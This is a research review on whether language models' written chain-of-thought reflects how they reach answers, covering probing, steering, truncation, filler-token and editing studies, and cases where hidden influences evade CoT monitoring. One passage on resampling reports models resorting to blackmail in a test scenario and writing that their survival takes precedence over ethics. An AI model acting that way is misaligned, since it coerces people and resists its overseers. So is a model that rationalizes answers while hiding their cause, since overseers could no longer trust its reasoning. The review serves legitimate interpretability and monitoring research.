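A probe given only the text can show how much of the score such features explain. Mendi and Bent (2026) used this control in *Why2Speak*, where Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and chose at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning, a probe on the model's activations predicted the choice with an AUC of 0.664, barely better than the 0.631 of a text-only probe. After the reasoning, the activation probe's AUC was 0.976. They also trained a version of the model to choose without reasoning. A probe on that version's activations at the prompt predicted its choice with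 an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 from the text alone.

Here the model seems to have decided while writing, which is a counterexample to the idea that reasoning models generally decide first. The activations before the reasoning could still have held the decision in a form that a linear probe cannot read. However, the method can detect early decisions, since it found one in the directly trained version.

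Even a direction that influences behavior contains parts that do not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separately trained network that splits activations into many features, few of them active at once. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%.

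They then removed features while the model, under instructions to deceive, labeled statements true or false. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Yet removing the probe-only features changed the probe's output far more than removing the shared ones did. When the researchers repeated the test with five random seeds, removing the shared features still changed more answers, but the gap was smaller (10.5% against 5.9%). So a feature's weight in a probe is a poor guide to how much the model relies on it.

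### The word about to be written

A model's reasoning often mentions several candidate answers before settling on one. Just before the model writes a candidate's name, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it. A probe may detect the upcoming name, which a researcher may mistake for the final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two by training two probes of the same kind on the same tokens, one to predict the next candidate the model would mention and the other to predict its final answer.

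They used synthetic puzzles in which nothing on the surface gives the answer away. In each correct solution that named a wrong candidate first, they read Qwen3.5-4B's activations one token before the first such mention, when the model had not yet named the right one. The probe identified the upcoming candidate 96.6% of the time and the final answer 22.1% of the time. Guessing the final answer at random would succeed 18.6% of the time. For the upcoming candidate, which is always a wrong one here, a probe that had learned only to rule out the right answer would reach 23.4%. The difference between the two improvements over these baselines is:

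(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70

Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with a difference of 0.575.

The probe could read the final answer only when the model was about to write it. Its accuracy was at chance sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before, and 86% one token before. To test the probe's sensitivity, Han and colleagues added the answer's representation to the activations at a tenth of full strength, and accuracy rose from 22.1% to 31.7%. The probe would therefore have detected a fairly weak signal of that kind, though the model could encode its answer in some other way.

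They also replaced the activations just before one candidate's name with those from just before another's. The model then wrote the other name in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when they replaced nothing. This test, which they call exploratory, suggests that what the probe reads at these tokens has much more control over the next name than over the final answer.

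A different experiment gave the opposite result. Han and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer MMLU questions with thinking on and used a probe that combined the activations of all the tokens so far. At points where the next option mentioned differed from the final answer, the probe predicted the final answer 63 percentage points better than its baseline, but the next option only 23 points better. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it was detecting the model's choice rather than the correct answer. The final answer was also readable before the reasoning had mentioned any option letter.

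The cause of the reversed result is unclear because the model, the task, the tokens and the type of probe all changed at once. Han and colleagues tried to vary the model and the task separately, but some of their probes did not train properly. A probe that combines everything written so far might also predict the answer from where the argument is heading, even if the model has not yet made a decision.

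### Which earlier results this affects

At the colon that Cox and colleagues studied, the model is about to write an argument, such as a sentence about which sport an athlete plays, and its answer comes later. The tool-use probe before the first reasoning token and the early probes that Mirtaheri and Belkin used on hinted questions are also applied when the model is about to write reasoning rather than its answer. None of these can succeed merely by reading an answer the model is about to write.

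A related problem might affect them, though Han and colleagues did not test for it. If a model is about to write that the iPhone did not exist in 1945, a probe could predict the right answer from activations that encode that premise. The activations would then contain the first step of the reasoning, but not necessarily its conclusion.

Nearby text is more likely to confound probes inside the reasoning. The high scores that Esakkiraja and colleagues found at the end of the reasoning are weak evidence about when the model decided, because by then it has usually written its choice or is about to. The dip they found near the start may have a similar cause, since the model is typically restating the request there and its activations may mostly encode the next few words. The decision could still be encoded at other tokens, where a probe on one token would miss it.

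Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, also used probes inside the reasoning to find the step at which the answer becomes stable. They located that step from the answer probabilities, so the confound mainly concerns what their probes read. It could also affect the activation reader that Jo used on the car-wash question, but only in the runs that ended in "walk", because the reader mostly gave "walk" even when the model was about to write "drive".

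Two of Han and colleagues' results come from probes at the prompt. On the synthetic puzzles, the probe predicted the final answer no better than chance, though Qwen3.5-4B went on to solve nearly all of them. On MMLU, the probe reached 26.6% accuracy, where chance is 25%, even though it easily detected a weak artificial signal. Early answers are common on questions that a model can settle by recognition or recall, but these probes did not detect them elsewhere.

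### What steering can show

Researchers can use steering, but not probes, to test whether a direction is only a by-product of reading the question. If it were, pushing along it should change the answer no more than pushing along other directions. In most of these experiments, it changed the answer more. The direction can therefore influence the answer, but it may not have determined the answer in an ordinary run.

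The size of the pushes is one reason for doubt. Because w is the difference between the two group averages, α = 1 already moves the average "no" activation to the average "yes". The steered model that called Lionel Messi a basketball player was pushed with α = 8. The figures in the tool-use table come from α = 12, or 30 for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL. In the other three combinations, the weakest push, α = 4, changed 3% to 16% of decisions. Strong pushes may be necessary because the model can recompute its answer from the prompt, and a few answers did change at α = 2. But most of the striking examples come from activations far outside the range the model normally produces.

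A model that invents reasons for an imposed answer is capable of rationalizing, so anyone who relies on its reasoning can no longer assume that a coherent argument must have produced the answer. This does not show how often the model rationalizes when nobody interferes. Similarly, if a debating coach assigns a student a position by coin toss and she argues for it convincingly, she shows that she can defend a view she did not reach by argument, but this gives no reason to think that she formed her other opinions that way.

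Another possible explanation for the invented reasons is that steering toward "plausible" changes what the model represents about Messi, so that the model's text accurately reflects a belief the experimenter corrupted. Cox and colleagues respond that the false premises match the conclusion too well to be random damage. To make a statement about a free throw plausible, the model has to assign Messi to basketball in particular. But a model that works out what would make the statement true might produce the same match, whether the answer changes first and the premise follows or both change together.

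Neutralizing the early signal would reveal more about ordinary runs than pushing the model toward the wrong answer. An experimenter could set the activation along w to a neutral value at the prompt and leave the rest of the run alone. If the model still reached the same answer by the same steps, either the signal was unnecessary or the model rebuilt it. If the answer became uncertain and the steps also changed, the signal was shaping the text in normal use, which would be evidence that the model plans backward even when no answer is imposed on it.

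### The same early answer in three kinds of text

Even a perfect version of that experiment would not identify rationalization, because a model can have its answer early without rationalizing. Claude 3.5 Haiku had its rhyme ready before it wrote the second line of the carrot couplet. A model also has its answer early when it recognizes the iPhone as an anachronism and then explains when the iPhone appeared, or when it takes an option from a hint at the start and builds a case for it. A probe could detect the early answer in all three cases, and steering could change both the ending and the words before it. But the couplet offers no reasons that could be rationalizations, and the explanation about the iPhone may be completely accurate.

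Rationalization does not require an early answer either, since nudged reasoning can reach a hinted answer without one. One of the clearest early decisions in these studies, with an AUC of 0.997, involved no rationalization, because it came from the version of Qwen3-8B that Mendi and Bent trained to choose without writing any reasoning.

The iPhone explanation differs from the hinted one in whether the early answer depends on the reason the text later gives. Researchers could test this by swapping features, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California. For the sports questions, they could replace the representation of Messi's sport while the model reads the question, then check the probe at the colon. If the probe's output changed from "implausible" to "plausible", the early answer would depend on the fact the model later cites, and the stated reason would be real even though it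 came after the answer. If the output stayed the same while the model still cited his sport, that fact probably did not determine the answer.

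## Testing whether the reasoning can still change the answer

A model that has an answer before it starts to reason might still change it while reasoning. Probes at the prompt can't show whether this is possible, because they read activations from before the reasoning exists. Researchers test it by altering the reasoning text and checking whether the final answer changes (the revision effect). They alter the text in several ways, each based on a different assumption about how the model will respond.

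### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the text

Most of these tests go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, the 2023 paper in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic studied a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question, about four sentences long on average, and altered them in four ways:

- *Truncation*: they cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer immediately.
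- *Inserted mistakes*: a second model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the original model continued from there.
- *Filler text*: they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, to see whether it helps only by giving the model more tokens to compute over.
- *Paraphrase*: a second model reworded the reasoning, to see whether the exact wording carried hidden information.

In one question, 30% of a population owned a TV, and 24% of those owners had at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. The inserted mistake changed the model's answer by turning 24% into 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

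The table shows how much truncating the reasoning or inserting mistakes into it changed the answers on five of the tasks. A score of 0 would mean that the answer never changed, wherever the reasoning was altered, and a score of 1 would mean that it always changed.

| Task | Truncation | Inserted mistakes | Accuracy gained by reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 points |
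| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

The model depended on its reasoning in algebra but hardly at all in school science, where it was right 96% of the time with or without reasoning. On LogiQA, reasoning often changed the model's answers without making them much more accurate, and on HellaSwag it made them less accurate. Larger models tended to depend on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the 175-billion-parameter model's answers less often than the 13-billion-parameter model's.

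Replacing the reasoning with dots did not make the model more accurate than answering immediately. Paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original. Lanham and colleagues treated each test as ruling out one kind of unfaithfulness, not as proof that the reasoning was faithful.

### Filler text is no longer neutral

The result for dots is out of date. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler, but cautioned against assuming the same of larger models. A December 2025 post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when it was first given filler such as "1 2 3".

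*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found similar gains in open models. On a task that required recalling two facts and adding them, 50 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Kimi K2 from 27.3% to 35.6%. These filler tokens helped only when they came between the question and the answer. Swapping the stored activations at the filler tokens between two examples swapped the answers, so the model was doing some of the computation at those tokens.

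*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that using Fibonacci numbers as filler slightly improved Qwen3-235B's accuracy on four-digit multiplication, but using lists of animals, fruits or colors reduced it almost to zero.

Replacing the reasoning with long filler is therefore a poor way to test what the model does without it. If the answer stays the same, the model may have computed it while processing the filler. If the answer changes, the filler may have disrupted a computation that didn't need the reasoning. Alongside their probes, Cox and colleagues used a single ellipsis, which at least gives the model very few extra tokens.

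### Inserted mistakes and difficulty

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, repeated the inserted-mistake test on a larger scale, collecting more than 21,000 continuations from Gemma 2 9B. They took reasoning that had led to a right answer and changed one step, for example by altering a number or ruling out the correct option.

The model followed the mistake to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K (school mathematics), 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Its normal accuracy fell in the same order, from 86.5% to 57.9%. The type of mistake mattered much less than the difficulty of the task. The model rarely followed wrong numbers to a wrong answer on GSM8K, but it did so in 64.5% of cases on multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard.

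When a model's answer stays the same after a step in its reasoning is altered, the model may have ignored the step, as Jia and Mu conclude happens on easy tasks, or it may have read the step, detected the error and corrected it. Among continuations that didn't follow the mistake, a judge model classified anywhere from 4.0% to 89.2% as ignoring it, depending on the judge's instructions. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 97% of a sample, so people can draw the distinction, but a judge model's figures mean little unless people check them.

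The restriction to right answers creates another ambiguity. A model that solves an easy problem again after the mistake will return to its original answer because that answer is correct, even if it had not settled on it beforehand.

### Resampling

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Thought Anchors* that truncation can miss the influence of an early sentence. Suppose an early sentence chooses a method that reliably leads to a crucial calculation twenty sentences later. If an experimenter cuts the text anywhere before that calculation, the model will answer badly, so the early sentence will seem to have contributed nothing.

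*Resampling* avoids this by letting the model write the rest of the reasoning again. For each sentence S, Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 continuations that kept S and 100 that started just before it. From the latter they used only those in which a sentence with a different meaning took the place of S, and they compared the final answers:

importance of S = D_KL[P(answer | S replaced) ‖ P(answer | S kept)]

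D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.

They tried both methods on a 14-billion-parameter model's solutions to ten hard mathematics problems. Calculations mattered most when judged by forced answers, but resampling gave the most weight to sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that went back on an earlier step. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first pursued the answer 20, multiplying five digits by four bits each. (The right answer is 19, because 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count.) The choice to multiply matters more than the multiplication itself, which is predictable once the model has made that choice.

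Resampling requires a model that sometimes writes something different, and the model solved each of these problems only 25% to 75% of the time. It also takes a lot of compute, with at least 100 runs for each sentence in responses that averaged 144 sentences. Another difficulty is that a model may write the removed idea again a few lines later.

Macar and colleagues dealt with this last problem by resampling until the idea no longer reappeared. They studied four reasoning models in a scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling, and the models' decisions hardly changed without them. Sentences that formed a plan had larger effects. Macar and colleagues suggest that the remarks about survival are more like post-hoc rationalizations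 than causes of the decisions.

That may be right, but the test removes only the sentence. Whatever in the scenario prompted the model to write about its survival is still there and could influence the decision directly. The sentence would then accurately report a cause of the decision without itself affecting the decision. An experimenter could check this by removing the threat to the model from the scenario and seeing whether blackmail becomes less common.

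### Performative reasoning

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared what a model's activations reveal about its answer with what its text reveals. They gave MMLU questions and harder ones from GPQA-Diamond to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. At successive points in the reasoning, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

- A probe combined the activations of all the tokens so far. (Probes on a single token did little better than chance.)
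- The model itself had to answer immediately, as in truncation.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer it indicated, or "N/A" if it indicated none.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the reader reached similar accuracy later. Boppana and colleagues call this *performative reasoning*, in which a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved more gradually.

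To quantify the difference, they fitted smooth curves to the accuracies and compared how steeply they rose:

gap = |average slope of the probe's accuracy − average slope of the reader's accuracy|

| Model and questions | Probe and reader | Forced answer and reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
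| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is sharp for DeepSeek-R1 but much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose gap on the harder questions is still about half as large as on MMLU. The measure also ignores any constant difference between the probe and the reader. If the probe were 40 points ahead throughout, the measured gap would be zero, even though the text lagged behind the activations. The accuracy curves are therefore better evidence than these summary figures.

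One MMLU question asked what "New World Order" meant as a historical term. The probe predicted B with more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. The remark about recalling is misleading if the model already had the answer. But nothing suggests that B came from anything other than the model's knowledge of history, so this is not clearly a rationalization.

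Backtracking might be performative too. Boppana and colleagues looked for steps in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. Such steps made up 2.0% of all steps in the 215 of 522 MMLU responses where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, and 4.5% in the other responses. Backtracking is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, but the abstract's claim that these steps occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts in belief is too strong.

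Reconsideration in the text is also a poor guide to when the model's belief shifts. DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations on MMLU were about twice as common after a jump in the probe's output as elsewhere, but this was not true on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, they tended to come before the jump, and the patterns changed with the size of the analysis window. The timing can be clearer in individual cases. On a question about Python 3, DeepSeek-R1 favored an answer based on Python 2 until step 38, when it wrote about the difference between the versions. Its written answer and the probe's prediction then changed to a new answer at about the same time.

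### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues located the point where the answer settles by using forced answers. They stopped the reasoning after each sentence *i*, asked for an answer and recorded the model's confidence in it, pᵢ. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence that raises this confidence the most:

i* = the value of *i* that maximizes pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

Suppose the confidence is 0.20 before any reasoning, then 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.92 after each of four sentences (invented figures). The boundary is the third sentence.

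Any sequence has a largest step, so the formula would find a boundary even in a steady climb. The evidence for an abrupt change is that the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics.

The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. Before the boundary, a model's confidence in one answer sometimes rose high before the model switched to another. After it, the reasoning often included hedges and rechecks, but confidence in the answer stayed high. Scalena and colleagues call this later text *epiphenomenal*, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

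They also tested the two parts by corrupting numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. They changed randomly chosen numbers by up to 5 in either direction, then asked for the answer. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same.

| Share of numbers corrupted | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

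The difference is large, but the study's design favors it. Scalena and colleagues dropped any question that the model answered correctly without reasoning, and any in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This filter guarantees that something in each remaining trace mattered. It also excludes answers the model could recall, so the boundary positions don't show how often a model has its answer from the start. That may be partly why they found the choice of model more important than difficulty, while Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty mattered a great deal.

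The comparison is also uneven. When the researchers corrupted numbers after the boundary, they kept the whole text, so the model could still read an intact derivation. But they tested corrupted numbers before the boundary with everything after it deleted, so the model had no later text to recover from. The answer would probably change more easily in the shortened text even if both parts mattered equally. A fairer test would corrupt the earlier numbers and leave the later text in place. If that text restated the results, many more answers might stay the same.

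The results for heavier corruption are also evidence against the word "epiphenomenal". Corrupting half of the numbers after the boundary changed 28% of the answers, so the model was still using that text. Reasoning that did not change an answer may still have been able to, just as an accountant who adds up a column twice and gets the same total would have corrected it if the second sum had been different. Scalena and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that the later text is useless to the model.

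### Why low influence does not prove rationalization

Reasoning text can leave an answer unchanged when the model has already derived the answer and is checking it, when it has recalled the answer and is explaining it, or when it has taken the answer from a hint and is writing an argument that hides the source. Only the last is rationalization, but studies often treat all three as the same failure.

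Cutting off the last few sentences would probably leave the answer unchanged in every case. Removing all the reasoning, or removing the hint, should give different results:

| Where the answer came from | Cut the last few sentences | Remove all the reasoning | Remove the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived in the text, then checked | Same answer | Answer often changes | Same answer |
| Recalled, then explained | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
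| Taken from a hint that the text hides | Same answer | Same answer | Answer often changes |

These predictions apply only to clear cases, because a model can combine a weak memory with a hint. They show that tests on the text alone can't distinguish a recalled answer from a hinted one.

In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li measured the strength of a model's initial belief by its confidence when it answered directly. When Mistral 7B had a strong belief about a common-sense question, it tended to write shorter reasoning that focused more on its chosen answer and less on why the others were wrong. The relevance and conclusiveness of the reasoning were also less closely related to how much it helped the model reach its answer than when the belief was weaker.

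They also gave one model reasoning that another had written to support a different answer. On common-sense questions, OLMo 2 7B followed Mistral's reasoning 78% of the time when its own belief was weak, but only 50% of the time when it was strong. These results compare different questions, so other differences between the questions could explain part of the pattern. Even so, confident models that had received no hint produced brief, one-sided reasoning with little influence on the answer, which looks a lot like rationalization.

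### Why high influence does not rule it out

If a hint influences the steps of a model's reasoning, and those steps determine the answer, the written reasoning has a large effect on the answer but may still hide the main cause. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden causes when models could not answer without reasoning. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models on difficult tasks, including medical diagnosis, and selected cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the target answer without reasoning first.

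They then compared how often the model reached the right diagnosis with and without one attribute of the patient, such as sex:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is the rate with the attribute in the prompt and p₀ the rate without it. If the model were right in 50% of runs with the attribute and 40% without it (invented figures), R would be 0.2, meaning that the attribute influenced at least a fifth of its correct answers. In the experiment, sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses that required reasoning, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

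Bürger and colleagues explain how this is possible. A model might need written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but take the patient's age into account separately, without mentioning it. The reasoning is then necessary for the answer but not for the influence of age.

They say that these failures cannot be rationalization, because the model could not have given the answer before reasoning. That rules out an answer fixed at the start, but not rationalization through nudged steps. Their medical example is not a strong case of this, because a patient's sex can be good evidence for a diagnosis. An explanation that leaves it out is incomplete, but its influence on the answer may be proper. It would be more worrying if an irrelevant attribute affected an answer in the same way.

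The results with filler text also suggest that a model which fails when it has to answer immediately may need only the extra tokens, not the words in them. The gains from filler are modest, so this probably doesn't explain most of these failures.

### Edits that change what they measure

Anyone who edits a model's reasoning to see how the model uses it assumes that the edit doesn't alter how the model uses it. A study from Brown University, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, found that this assumption can fail. They had GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers in a fixed format. To add 111 and 435, for example, the text runs:

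111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546

They then changed one number, such as the second 511 to 611, and checked whether the next result became 641. Averaged across steps, the model followed the change only 39.3% of the time. Near the end, where it only had to copy the total, it copied the altered total in about half the runs and wrote the original in the rest. The usual interpretation is that much of the working justified an answer the model had already reached, rather than causing it.

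When the model could continue freely after an edit introduced an error, it openly corrected the error in 44 of 60 cases that the researchers labeled by hand. In two, it followed the error to a wrong total. In eight, it reasoned with the error but still gave the right total, so the answer did not follow from the written reasoning. In the other six, it added a step that brought the working back to the right total. For 252 + 175, for example, it continued from an error with "252 + 500 - 325" and reached 427. It is hard to see where 325 came from unless the model already represented 427, so this looks like backward planning toward a known answer.

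Cases where the model openly corrects the inserted mistake are harder to interpret. The model may have detected an error in the sum, or that the working no longer led to an answer it already had. Either way, it was using the altered text. Kang and colleagues point out that this is a problem for the original test with inserted mistakes, because Lanham and colleagues counted an unchanged final answer as a sign of post-hoc reasoning.

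Kang and colleagues tested whether the edit had changed the mechanism by intervening on the model's attention, which controls how much information each token takes from earlier ones. They recorded attention patterns on ordinary additions and forced the model to use them on the edited text. At the step that adds 30, the model then followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention was not fixed. Attention patterns from other edited additions gave only 14.7%, so fixing the attention did not by itself cause the increase.

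Kang and colleagues also inserted the altered number at different layers of the model. It mostly determined the result when inserted in layers 5 to 19, but not in earlier or later layers. They suggest that the early layers detect the inconsistency, so the model can shift its attention elsewhere. An intermediate result may therefore cause the next one in an ordinary run, but no longer do so when someone edits it.

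A simpler example shows the same problem. The number 511 appears twice in the working, first as a result and then as the start of the next sum. Changing only the first copy altered the following total in 9.4% of runs, and changing only the second did so in 21.1%. Changing both altered it every time. The model could rely on this number, but editing only one copy made the text contradict itself and hid most of the dependence.

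The attention experiment also has weaknesses, since patterns borrowed from other additions are artificial and the shift was less pronounced at most of the other steps the researchers examined. The model can also do these sums without any working, so it can reach the answer another way when part of the text is wrong. It may not be able to do so in a harder problem, though Kang and colleagues expect similar effects there because each step is still easy. Changing every copy of a number, or resampling the step so that the model writes its own alternative, would avoid the contradiction, but neither guarantees that the model then works as it would have without the intervention.
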